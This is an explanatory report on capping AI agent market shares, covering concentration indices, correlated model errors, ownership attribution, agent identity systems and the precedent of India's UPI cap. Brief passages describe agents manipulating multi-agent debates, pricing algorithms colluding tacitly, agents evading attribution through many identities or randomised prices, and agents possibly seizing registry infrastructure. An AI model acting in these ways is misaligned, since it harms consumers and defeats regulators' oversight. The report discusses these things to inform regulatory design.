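| AI compute used by five developers, December 2025 (Epoch AI) | OpenAI, 28% | 2,220 | 4.5 | All other users, including Chinese developers |

The figure for compute used depends heavily on what counts as the total. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Google and Meta, for example, use a great deal to choose advertisements and recommend content. If so, each developer's share of all AI compute would be less than half as large, and the five would contribute fewer than 560 points to the index.

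Uncertainty in the estimates would also make a cap harder to enforce. The 90% range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million. DeepMind has 26% of the five developers' total at the middle estimate and 36% at the top of the range, if the others are unchanged. An outside observer could not tell whether DeepMind was breaching a cap of 30% of that total.

Compute used has a clear advantage over tokens and revenue as a measure because it covers models that a company runs only for itself. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving customers. A developer that kept its best model for its own staff could rank near the top by compute even with little revenue and no public traffic.

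### Ten vendors on three models

Suppose ten companies sell agents and each has 10% of the market. The HHI is 1,000, which is low. If five of the companies build on one model, three on another and two on a third, the models' shares are 50, 30 and 20%, and the HHI measured by model is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. The effective number falls from ten to 2.6, although customers still see ten brands.

The 30 AI agent products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued rely almost entirely on three model families. Of the companies that make them, only the leading American developers and the Chinese developers run their own models. Twenty of the 30 products also support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The standard makes it easier to change suppliers, but a security flaw in it could affect most of the products at once.

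A list of products can't give an HHI by model, because it counts an agent with ten million users the same as one with ten thousand. Counting the models on offer has the same weakness. LM Market Cap's *Provider Market Share Tracker* gives an HHI of 779 and describes the market as competitive, but it bases each supplier's share on the number of models in its catalogue, whether or not anyone uses them.

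Concentration is even greater among the companies that supply AI developers with cloud computing and chips. In 2023, three companies had 74% of the global cloud market and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers use, according to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Nvidia's share alone puts the HHI for those chips at 8,100 or more. The European policy think tank cep found that competition among models was stronger than it had expected, while Nvidia's dominance in chips had grown. A cap on agent vendors would therefore apply to the part of the industry where it is probably least needed.

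### Models that fail together

Even ten vendors with ten different models would not be ten independent risks if the models tended to make the same mistakes. The usual measure of this is a correlation, ρ. It is 0 when one agent's errors carry no information about another's and 1 when the agents always err together. Suppose that each of N agents makes errors with variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

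[Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N−1)ρ] / N

The average of N independent agents' estimates would have a variance of σ²/N. So N correlated agents carry as much information as N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this result for repeated votes by a model. At ρ = 0.5, ten agents count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. A hundred count as just under 2, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

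Copies of one agent add very little independent information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same item ten times and found that the ten ratings together carried only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

Models from different developers are somewhat more independent of each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and the majority's view counted as correct. Across all 36 pairs of models, the average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges.

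The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation, the majority vote of nine equally accurate but independent judges was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The first five models provided nearly all the benefit, and adding the other four raised the effective number by only 0.2. On two further sets of questions, the effective number was 2.4 and 2.5.

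These tests are narrow, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of more than 350 models, gives some reason to doubt that better models are more independent. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

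Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would leave out only 0.3%. Comparing with random rankings overstates the models' effect, since twenty careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable.

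*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has a similar problem. It compared three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. But part of that correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this a general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam without copying from each other. The researchers reanalysed one of the datasets from Kim and colleagues, and a similar one, using a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly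 negative.

The next experiment by Jo and colleagues weakens the objection. When they applied the method only to OpenAI's models, which should make similar errors, they found almost no correlation. The correlation appeared only as they added other developers' models. If all the models in a sample are similar, a question they all get wrong just looks difficult. The researchers conclude that their data can't show which explanation is right.

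Kohli partly avoids this circularity by measuring difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in the main test. Still, a question that people find easy might be hard for all language models.

The dispute over why models fail together affects whether a cap would help. If the cause is that they learned from the same data by the same methods, a cap that made room for developers with other methods could help, but extra developers won't help if some questions are simply hard. In either case, a customer who spreads work across several vendors is less protected than the HHI implies.

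One formula combines the two kinds of effective number. If H is the HHI as a fraction and every pair of operators has the same correlation ρ, the effective number of independent operators is 1/(H + ρ(1−H)). In the market of four operators, the 30% cap raises this number from 3.2 to 3.6 if ρ is zero. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the increase is only from 1.72 to 1.78, so the cap would give almost no protection against shared errors.

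### Where one market ends

Market share depends on how the market is defined, and the market for a general-purpose model is hard to define because the same model can draft contracts, answer customers and write software. *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings working paper, suggests that the potential market may eventually be the entire economy.

Suppose that writing software makes up half of all the work agents do, which is roughly its share of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies by use. An operator with 60% of the software work and 10% of the rest has 35% overall. A 40% cap would restrict this operator only if the regulator treated software as a separate market, so the operator will argue for counting all agent work as one market.

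Measuring concentration only within narrow markets can miss a model's reach across them. A model with 30% of each of twenty sectors would satisfy a 40% cap in every sector, yet a fault in it would affect all twenty on the same day. An HHI for each sector would not reveal this risk. Regulators need a measure across sectors to assess the risk of simultaneous failure, and they probably need a measure within each sector to assess effects on prices.

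Competition authorities usually set a market's boundary by asking whether a single firm that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If it could, the market is wide enough. If too many customers would switch to other products, the authority adds those products and repeats the test. The test assumes fairly stable prices, but the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or almost 6% a month. A seller that held its price steady for a month would therefore end up more than 5% above the trend.

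Market boundaries are disputed even for chips. Nvidia's 90% is a share of graphics processors, which leaves out the chips Google designs for itself. Those chips provide about three quarters of Google's compute, and Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute, so they make up nearly a fifth of the total. Nvidia's share of AI compute therefore can't be much above 80%. Nvidia is still dominant, but its contribution to the HHI falls from 8,100 to at most 6,600.

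Any figure also goes out of date quickly. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and found that a model stays among the best for its price for only a few months. A cap based on last year's market shares could restrain a firm that had already lost its lead.

### Rivals that supply and own one another

The HHI treats every firm as a separate competitor, which describes this industry poorly. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI, and SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Two of Anthropic's four rivals in the table of compute use therefore supply it with compute, and Google is also an investor in it.

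Economists use a modified HHI to account for stakes that firms hold in their rivals. If one firm owns a fraction β of a rival but has no say in running it, the modified index adds β times the product of the two firms' shares. It does so because the owner loses less when a customer leaves for a rival whose profits it partly receives, and so has less reason to compete on price. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had 25.8% and 19.4% of the five developers' compute. A hypothetical 10% stake of one in the other would add 50 points to the index of 2,220, and a full merger would add about 1,000.

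That small adjustment probably understates the link between them. A company that leases compute to a rival can raise the price or refuse to renew the lease, and neither the ordinary index nor the modified one includes a term for that.

Investment can also distort market shares. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the investor's chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales without any money from an outside customer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "circular financing" for longer versions of this loop, in which one company invests in another, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. Some loops are ordinary business between firms that need each other's products, while others may serve to inflate the companies' value.

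Cen and colleagues built a program to trace such links by searching the web for news reports, press releases and company blogs. A language model then picks out who supplies, funds, owns or competes with whom. By October 2026 the program had gathered more than 13,000 documents, which describe relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The resulting map is densest around the 36 model developers that served as its starting points, and it omits deals that the companies kept private. A regulator can use it to spot a loop, but would need the contracts to work out how much control each investor or landlord has.

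## Deciding which agents count as one party

A cap works only if the regulator adds up everything that one party holds. An operator with 45% of a market that has a 30% cap could move a third of its business to a second company it controls, leaving holdings of 30% and 15%, both within the limit. A party with share x needs x/c identities, rounded up, to stay within a cap of c, so even a monopolist needs just four under a 30% cap. A lower cap takes more effort to escape, since the 45% holder would need nine identities under a 5% cap.

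An operator gains by splitting into several identities if the extra identities cost less than the business they protect. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) models buyers who split their purchases among fake identities to pay less. A rational buyer in the model creates either no fake identities or an unlimited number, depending on what each one costs. Under a fixed cap, an operator gains nothing from further splitting once every piece is under the limit. A tax that rises with size may therefore lead operators to create many tiny identities, while a cap leads them to create a few large ones, which look much more like ordinary companies.

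AI agents can create another identity with almost no effort or money. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), a study of communities whose members pay one another in an internal currency, concludes that nobody can effectively prevent multiple identities unless the system ties them to something in the real world, such as a credit card. If identities are free, a member's best strategy is to create as many as possible. Members who don't do this earn less, so they have a growing incentive to start.

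An operator can gain influence by creating many identities, even if each new one has little. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for a knowledge base that agents maintain, starts every new identity at a minimum weight. If that weight were a hundredth of an established reviewer's, a thousand new identities would together have as much weight as ten established reviewers. The paper acknowledges this problem and recommends charging operators for registration, limiting how fast they can create identities and looking for suspicious patterns of behaviour.

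An attacker can also gain influence without creating any identities. Reid and colleagues describe research on debates in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents. Those agents argued confidently for the attacker's chosen answer and drew the others towards it. Checking that every participant was a distinct agent would not have revealed the attack.

### One market counted five ways

In an invented market for shopping agents, four operators run 10,000 copies between them, and each copy sells the same amount. Alder has 24% of the market, Birch 16%, Cedar 34% and Dogwood 26%. A holding company called Grove owns both Alder and Birch. Alder and Dogwood use model X, and Birch uses model Y. Cedar uses model Y for sales that make up 10% of the market and model Z for sales that make up 24%. Every operator spreads its agents over several accounts, none of which has more than 9% of the market.

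| Counted by | Largest holdings | Over a 30% cap | What the count gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 0.01% each | Nobody | An operator can grow without limit by starting more copies |
| Account | Up to 9% each | Nobody | An operator can open more accounts |
| Operator | Cedar 34%, Dogwood 26% | Cedar | Overlooks Grove, which has more of the market than Cedar |
| Underlying model | X 50%, Y 26%, Z 24% | Model X | Adds two rivals together and overlooks Cedar |
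| Ultimate owner | Grove 40%, Cedar's owner 34% | Grove and Cedar's owner | Overlooks control without ownership, and the dependence of half the market on X |

Counting each running copy of an agent as a separate party works poorly even when no one is trying to evade the limits. Under the definition in *IDs for AI Systems*, asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance, so the number of parties would depend on how often users did this. Counting accounts can overstate or understate the number of parties, because one operator may have dozens of accounts, while a reseller may serve hundreds of unrelated customers through one.

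If agents are counted by model, an operator cannot comply on its own. If Alder shrank and Dogwood grew by the same amount, model X would still have 50%. Counting by model also requires knowing which model an agent really uses, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists swapping models at runtime among the threats to agent identity. Counting by model is still the right method when the risk is a fault shared by agents that use the same model.

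Counting agents by their ultimate owner comes closest to measuring power over prices. But the count depends on how ownership is defined, and real companies rarely own one another as simply as Grove owns Alder and Birch.

### How existing law adds holdings together

American limits on commodity speculation cap the position one person may hold or control in contracts for goods such as sugar and natural gas. Under *Limits on Positions*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), a person must add together the positions in every account whose trading they control and every account in which they have an ownership or equity interest of 10% or more. People who act under an express or implied agreement count as a single person.

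The ownership test counts the whole position, not just the owner's portion. Under a similar rule for AI, an investor that owned 10% of each of four operators, each with 10% of the market, would count as holding 40% of the market, though its proportional stake would be only 4%. The same operator's share could count toward several investors, so the attributed shares could total far more than 100%, which is workable for a cap on each party but not for an HHI.

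An owner with a stake above 10% can avoid having the company's positions added to its own by showing that the two trade independently. Neither may know the other's trading decisions. They must use separately developed trading systems, work from separate physical locations and share no employees who control trading. They also can't share risk systems that would reveal one side's trades to the other side's traders. The owner files a notice in which a senior officer certifies all this, and the regulator can demand proof later. Passive investors in commodity pools, a type of investment fund, have a separate exemption, which ends at a 25% stake if the pool's operator is exempt from registration.

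Some of these conditions would work badly for AI agents. Two affiliated companies might write their own software around the same model, and it is debatable whether their systems would then count as separately developed. Separate offices would also mean little if both companies' agents ran in one data centre and read from a shared memory.

Another provision overrides these exemptions and requires anyone who holds or controls positions in several accounts or pools with "substantially identical trading strategies" to add those positions together in proportion to their stake. The provision seems clearly to cover copies of one trading agent. According to the National Law Review, however, the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the limits, extended relief in 2019 that confined the provision to deliberate attempts at evasion. Such relief brings back the question of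 intent, which a structural cap is supposed to avoid.

American takeover law defines ownership more by power over shares than by financial interest in them. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a company's shares must disclose it, so the 5% figure is a trigger threshold, not a cap. eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner* treats anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share as an owner of it, whether that power comes from a contract, an understanding or some other relationship. A person also counts as the owner of shares they have the right to acquire within 60 days and shares they have put in a trust to evade disclosure.

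A voting cap could use this definition. A firm whose agents decided how to vote the tokens of a thousand clients would count as the holder of all those tokens, even if it owned none. Under a cap on compute, a developer's total could similarly include chips that it directs but another company owns.

Congress also anticipated that members of a syndicate could each stay below the disclosure threshold while together buying enough shares to influence a company. The law therefore treats people who "act as a group" in acquiring, holding or disposing of shares as one person. In a Federal Register release (2023), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained that a group doesn't need an express agreement. Informal coordination towards a common purpose can be enough, but similar actions alone are not conclusive. Once a group exists, shares that any member buys from outsiders count as the group's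 purchases.

The SEC had proposed removing the reference to an agreement from its rule. Many investors objected that ordinary conversations between shareholders might then make them a group. The SEC replied that it had never meant to cover people with no agreement or concerted action between them, and it issued guidance instead of changing the wording.

### Tying agents to people

All these tests assume that an investigator can trace an account to a person or company. For AI agents, this requires technical systems that are mostly still at the design stage. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it is too early to tell whether these systems will be effective or practical at scale.

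The simplest option is an agent identifier, a unique string that accompanies an agent's messages or transactions. A digital signature can prove who issued the identifier but not, on its own, that the agent presenting it is the one it belongs to, because someone may have copied it onto another agent. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore also recommends binding the identifier to each output.

Even a secure identifier may not show whether two agents have the same owner. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one provider's domain, from global ones that work across the internet. An operator with 12% of sales on each of three equally large marketplaces has 12% of their combined sales, but with local identifiers alone it would look like three operators with 4% each.

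*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking an agent's actions to its user, developer and deployer. A regulator could then use one set of records to add up holdings by any of the three. The same records could also reveal what a person's agents had been doing across many services. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests including the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, and perhaps showing it only to government authorities, but warns that anyone who obtains the information can pass it on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use identifiers to single out particular agents and their users.

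A registry proposed by Tomašev and colleagues goes further. It would link each agent to its verified legal owner in a central directory, and no agent could enter the market without an entry. The directory would prove that a real person or company is responsible for each agent, but not that the owners are independent of one another. An operator could register half of its agents through a friendly firm, and every entry would be valid. The registry would also have to record who owns each company, and even then it could miss a private side agreement.

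Such a directory reduces privacy more than a bare identifier does, because whoever runs it can look up the owner of every agent in the market. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that powerful interests, or the agents themselves, could take control of such central infrastructure and use it against its intended purpose.

When an agent creates another agent, a rule must determine whether the new one inherits its identity. Under *SAGA* (2025), a security design for systems of agents, only human users can register an agent, so an agent's copy of itself has to use the original's identity and keys and has only the original's permissions. A hundred copies therefore still count as one agent. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) instead gives each copy its own identifier and each sub-agent a verifiable link to its parent. This shows which agent did what, but someone must follow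 the links before adding up holdings. The links also expose how the owner divides up its work.

Either method proves descent only for agents created inside the system. An agent could pay a stranger to register a new agent on its behalf, and the stranger would appear as the owner. Agents can also have more than one parent. Tomašev and colleagues want agents that other agents create jointly to be linked to a legal owner too, but they don't explain how to divide such an agent's holdings between two owners. One option is to follow the commodity rule and count the whole holding against both.

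Personhood credentials prove that the holder is a distinct human being. They can do this without revealing the holder's name, by using biometrics or the person's links to other people. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of trust between AI agents and blockchains, neither method works for agents. The review mentions model fingerprints, statements from operators and financial deposits as possible substitutes. It also finds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities.

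Personhood credentials could still support a quota of agents per person. With a quota of ten, someone who wanted to flood a public consultation with a million agents would need 100,000 people to lend their credentials. But a company with 45% of a market could get under a 30% cap by splitting its share between two identities, and any company can find a second person. The credentials therefore suit small quotas for individuals but are nearly useless for market-share caps. Their anonymity protects users but also hides whether two holders work for the same company. Enrolment may also require people to hand over biometric data.

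### Agents that act alike without agreeing

Suppose ten companies each have 6% of a market, and each runs its own pricing agent. None of them owns any part of another, and their staff have never spoken. If all ten agents raise prices by 8% on the same morning, customers in 60% of the market are about as badly off as if a single company had done it. But under every attribution rule above, the companies would count as ten parties with 6% each. A 10% ownership test would not combine them because they hold no stakes in each other. The commodity provision on identical strategies covers only accounts that one person holds or controls, and the SEC would need some evidence of coordination.

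Agents can coordinate without anyone planning it. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating. Agents that share a model make correlated errors, and for the same reason they may also make the same choices.

A regulator could try to count agents that behave alike as one party. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for signs of price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. Such a search can show that agents behave alike, but it has trouble showing why. Shops that independently raise the price of umbrellas when it rains would produce a similar pattern. A cap that combined everyone who behaved alike would penalise companies for responding sensibly to the same news. Companies also couldn't calculate their own holdings, which would depend on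 how closely their rivals' behaviour resembled theirs. An agent could probably avoid being grouped with others by adding a little random variation to its prices.

Looking for a common source of influence may be more promising. The SEC considered but did not adopt a rule of this kind. If an investor privately revealed a forthcoming disclosure to get others to buy shares, the rule would have treated the investor and those who bought because of it as a group. In the pricing example, all ten agents might run on one developer's model and have raised prices because of an update to it. A regulator could then perhaps attribute the whole 60% to the developer because it shares power over the agents' decisions. That would stretch the takeover test, since influencing how a model generally behaves is a much looser kind of power than deciding how to vote a particular share.

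Even this approach fails if the agents run on different models and each has learned independently that matching its rivals' prices is profitable. A regulator could not attribute the 60% to any one party, so it would have to regulate the pricing itself.

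## Market-share caps

India's limit on payment apps is probably the closest existing model for a market-share cap on AI agents. It applies to software that acts for hundreds of millions of customers on a shared network. The body that set the limit has published rules on what to count, what to add together and what an app must do if it exceeds the limit. But in almost six years, that body has never enforced the limit against the two apps that exceed it.

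India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between bank accounts. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the network, but most customers use it through other companies' apps, mainly PhonePe and Google Pay. NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020) capped each of these third-party apps at 30% of the network's transactions from 1 January 2021. Apps already above 30% had two years to comply.

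### How India's cap works

NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) defines an app's market share as the number of successful payments its users make over three months, divided by all successful UPI payments in those months. The three-month window smooths out brief peaks. If the network handles 20 billion payments a month and an app's users make 5.6, 5.8 and 6.4 billion of them in successive months, the app has 32% in the last month but 29.7% over the window, so it stays within the cap.

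NPCI counts each payment entirely towards the payer's app, even when a shop requests the money through a different app. The cap therefore doesn't limit how many shops an app can sign up to receive money. NPCI also counts the number of payments rather than their value in rupees, so paying for a cup of tea counts as much as paying a month's rent.

NPCI includes refunds, cashback and payments to suppliers in the network's total but not in any app's own count, which slightly lowers every app's measured share. If these transfers made up a tenth of the total, an app with a 29% share by NPCI's measure would have about 32% of the remaining transfers.

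Large apps connect to UPI through several banks and have a separate "handle", the last part of a user's payment address, for each bank. NPCI adds all of an app's handles together, which prevents the easiest way of avoiding the cap, splitting payments among handles. But the procedure has no rule for two apps with one owner. Walmart controls both PhonePe and the retailer Flipkart, which launched its own payment app, super.money, in 2024. Under the ownership tests in American commodity law, the two apps would probably count as one party. The cap also excludes banks' own apps, according to Deccan Chronicle, although NPCI has reserved the right to extend it to them.

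NPCI sends an app a first alert when its market share reaches 25%, and the app has to acknowledge it. It sends a second alert above 27%, and the app must then show what it is doing to stay within the limit, such as cutting back on promotions. Above 30%, the app must stop taking new customers. Existing customers can still make payments and move their account to a new phone. Anyone who tries to join gets a message with the app's market share and the words "unfortunately, you'll have to wait a while".

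An app over the limit can ask for an exemption of up to six months, which NPCI may extend. During the exemption, the app may accept at most half of the people who apply to join. If it ignores the restrictions, NPCI can fine it or block its new users from the central system.

Few regulators could run such a cap as easily as NPCI can. It processes nearly all the payments, so it can calculate market shares from its own records and needs reports only for transfers that a bank settles internally. It can also block new users without the app's cooperation. No comparable central system handles the work of AI agents.

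### Two postponements and perhaps a third

Existing apps originally had until the end of 2022 to comply with the cap. Four weeks before that deadline, NPCI, the network's operator, extended it by two years in its *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022), citing UPI's potential for growth and the need for other banks and companies to reach more customers. In December 2024 it extended the deadline by another two years, to 31 December 2026, citing "various factors", as quoted in Inc42's *NPCI Extends Deadline For 30% Market Cap On UPI Apps Till 2026*.

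News reports disagree about how many times the deadline has been postponed. Finextra called the December 2024 postponement the second, while Telangana Today's *NPCI extends 30% volume cap deadline for UPI apps* (2025) called it the third. Two years earlier, Inc42's *NPCI Extends UPI Market Cap Deadline By Two Years* had already counted three. The circulars support a count of two. The higher counts seem to include the grace period for existing apps, which was part of the original rule.

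A third postponement now looks likely. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026), published on 30 November, reported that people familiar with the matter expect NPCI to defer the deadline again, probably by less than two years. NPCI had not yet decided and was waiting for the return of a fee that merchants would pay on UPI transactions, which smaller apps could spend on winning customers. In October, VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026) reported that the fee had been delayed until after the festival, and it was still not in place at the end of November. The fee may help small apps less than its supporters hope, because an app with 45% of the payments would presumably collect a large part of the income.

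| | October 2024 | October 2026 | Points above the cap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% | 15.1 |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% | 1.9 |
| Both | 85.1% | 77.0% | 17.0 |
| All other apps | 14.9% | 23.0% | |

PhonePe objects to the cap itself. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, says the company's size deters neither rivals nor investors. He says 450 million people use UPI and nothing stops competitors from signing up another 600 million who have yet to join. Nigam also argues that the cap is outdated. NPCI announced it as WhatsApp was entering the business, and more than 100 apps now compete, according to Free Press Journal's *'Lowest In World': PhonePe CEO Sameer Nigam Backs 0.4% MDR*. But he has said PhonePe would obey an order to stop taking new customers.

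PhonePe's technology chief, Rahul Chari, told Business Standard that the risk to the wider system was "a solved engineering problem", because a customer can replace one app with another. That is a reasonable answer to a brief outage, provided the other apps and their banks could handle almost half the country's payments at short notice. But it also weakens the company's case, because if the apps are interchangeable, a new customer loses little by having to use a different one.

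### Whether the cap reduced the two apps' shares

A cap can have an effect before anyone enforces it. Firms may shrink early to avoid a rush at the deadline, or investors may back smaller rivals because they expect the leaders to start turning customers away. The two leading apps lost a combined 8.1 percentage points of market share in two years, which might seem partly due to the cap.

The timing and the pattern of the losses both count against this. By Inc42's figures, PhonePe had nearly 50% and Google Pay nearly 35% in November 2022. Their combined share was still about 85% in October 2024, two months before the second deadline. It therefore did not fall as that deadline approached, but fell eight points as the next one did. PhonePe, which had by far the most reason to shrink, lost 2.6 points, while Google Pay lost 5.5.

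Neither app necessarily cut back. PhonePe's share would have fallen even as its payments grew if the whole network's payments grew slightly faster. UPI's monthly volume rose by about a quarter in the first of those two years alone, so PhonePe was almost certainly handling many more payments in 2026 than in 2024. Ordinary competition would explain the fall in share, though the cap may have encouraged some of the competitors. Nobody can separate the two causes from market shares alone, and since the cap has not been enforced, there is not enough reason to credit it with the fall.

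NPCI did enforce a different limit, against a newcomer. It let WhatsApp, which had about 500 million users in India, open its payment service to them only in stages. According to NPCI's *WhatsApp Pay Can Now Extend UPI Services To All Users in India* (2024), it lifted that restriction on 31 December 2024. News of the leaders' two-year extension broke the same day. For four years, NPCI had limited sign-ups for a company with the reach to challenge the leaders, but not for the leaders themselves, which held 85% of the market. NPCI may have had good reasons to phase in such a large service, but people who worry that caps protect incumbents can cite this case.

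### How long it takes to shrink to a cap

A 30% cap requires at least four firms, because three firms at the limit would serve only 90% of the market. In India, the apps other than PhonePe and Google Pay would have to raise their combined share from 23% to 40%. At the pace of the last two years, Google Pay would be under the cap in about eight months and PhonePe in more than eleven years.

Suppose that a firm with share s must come down to a cap c, and that it handles the same volume every year while the market grows at a rate g. Its share after t years is s/(1+g)ᵗ, so the time it needs is

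t = ln(s/c) / ln(1+g)

For a firm with 45% of a market that grows by 25% a year, this gives ln(1.5)/ln(1.25), or about 1.8 years. If the market grows by 10% a year, it takes 4.3 years. NPCI's measure would show the change some weeks later, because it averages over three months.

NPCI's procedure doesn't freeze an app's volume, however. It bars new customers and assumes that the app's share will then "reduce naturally". Existing customers can still make more payments. If the firm's volume grows at a rate h, the formula becomes

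t = ln(s/c) / ln((1+g)/(1+h))

In the next table, the market still grows by 25% a year. In every row except the last, this is because payments per user grow by 10% and the number of users grows by about 14%.

| What the firm with 45% does | Growth in its volume | Years to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Handles the same volume each year | 0% | 1.8 |
| Takes no new customers, and loses 5% of its old ones a year | 4.5% | 2.3 |
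| Takes no new customers, and loses none | 10% | 3.2 |
| Adds customers at half the market's rate | 17.5% | 6.6 |
| Takes no new customers, but all the market's growth comes from existing users | 25% | Never |

The fourth row roughly represents NPCI's exemption, under which an app may accept half of its applicants. A six-month exemption would lower the firm's share only from 45% to 43.6%, so NPCI would have to renew the exemption many times or end it with the firm still far above the cap.

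The bar on new customers works well only while many potential customers remain, as they still do in India. If PhonePe signed up nobody else and every newcomer joined a rival and paid as often as existing users do, its share would fall to 30% once about 226 million people had joined. That is a little over a third of the 600 million whom Nigam describes as still available. He uses that figure to argue that the cap is unnecessary, but it also suggests that the cap could work without taking an app away from anyone. Each time NPCI postpones the cap, fewer future customers remain. If it waits until nearly everyone has joined, it will have to restrict existing users or give up on 30%.

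NPCI might also raise the limit, though Business Standard reports that this is uncertain. A source quoted in its report said that even with a 40% cap, PhonePe would have to lose about five percentage points of market share. A 40% cap could leave only three firms in the market.

For AI agents, barring new customers would probably do much less to reduce an operator's share. A person can make only so many payments in a day, but a company that already has an account can go from ten agents to ten thousand. If a market for agents doubled every year, a firm with a 45% share and constant volume would fall to 30% in about seven months. If its existing customers also doubled their use every year, its share would not fall at all. To lower the share, a regulator would have to limit the volume of work itself, and the operator would then have to turn away jobs from customers who already depend on it. NPCI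 designed its procedure to avoid that kind of disruption.

### Bank deposits and Texas power stations

Two American caps have been in force for decades, and large companies have had to plan around them. They treat growth in opposite ways.

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which allowed banks to expand across state lines, bars regulators from approving an interstate acquisition that would leave the buyer with more than 10% of insured deposits in the United States. A bank with 9% of deposits can therefore buy one with 0.9% but not one with 1.5%. Congress later extended the restriction to more kinds of institutions and added a similar 10% limit, based on liabilities, for mergers of large financial companies.

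A bank can also reach 15% by opening branches and paying better interest, without buying another bank. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have both held more than 10%. The deposit cap never obliges a bank to turn a depositor away, unlike the asset cap that the Federal Reserve placed on Wells Fargo after misconduct. It is also simple to enforce, because banks need approval for a merger anyway. The regulator calculates the share once, before the deal, and doesn't have to undo a completed merger.

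The cap makes an exception for failing banks. This allowed JPMorgan, the country's biggest bank and already above the limit, to take over most of First Republic Bank after it collapsed in 2023. Regulators had a good reason to allow the purchase, since a large buyer could protect depositors over a single weekend, but it also made JPMorgan larger. Regulators enforcing an AI version of the cap would face pressure to make the same exception if a popular agent company failed and only the market leader had enough compute to take on its customers.

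A limit on acquisitions would have done little to slow the leading AI developers, which have grown mainly by signing up customers. Kapoor and colleagues worry that incumbents will buy promising rivals early, and a limit would help with that. But a company can get much of a rival's value without buying it. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, while Inflection remained a separate company.

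Texas limits the size of power generation companies regardless of how they grew. Under the 1999 law that opened the state's electricity market, a company and its affiliates may not together own and control more than 20% of the generating capacity located in, or able to deliver electricity to, their region. A company over the limit must give the state's utility commission a plan to reduce its share. It can reduce its share by selling or swapping power stations, or by selling the right to their output for several years.

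Building a power station counts the same as buying one, so how much a company can add depends on its rivals' capacity. In a region with 100 gigawatts, a company that owns 19 can build only another 1.25 before it reaches the 20% limit, because each new plant adds to the region's total as well as to the company's holding. At exactly 20%, it may add one gigawatt for every four that others add. If its rivals instead closed 5 gigawatts of old plant, the company would reach the limit without building anything, because its 19 gigawatts would be 20% of the remaining 95.

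A deposit cap lets a successful bank keep growing, while the Texas cap may stop the cheapest producer from building more. That makes the Texas cap more costly, but it alone guarantees that there will be at least five companies.

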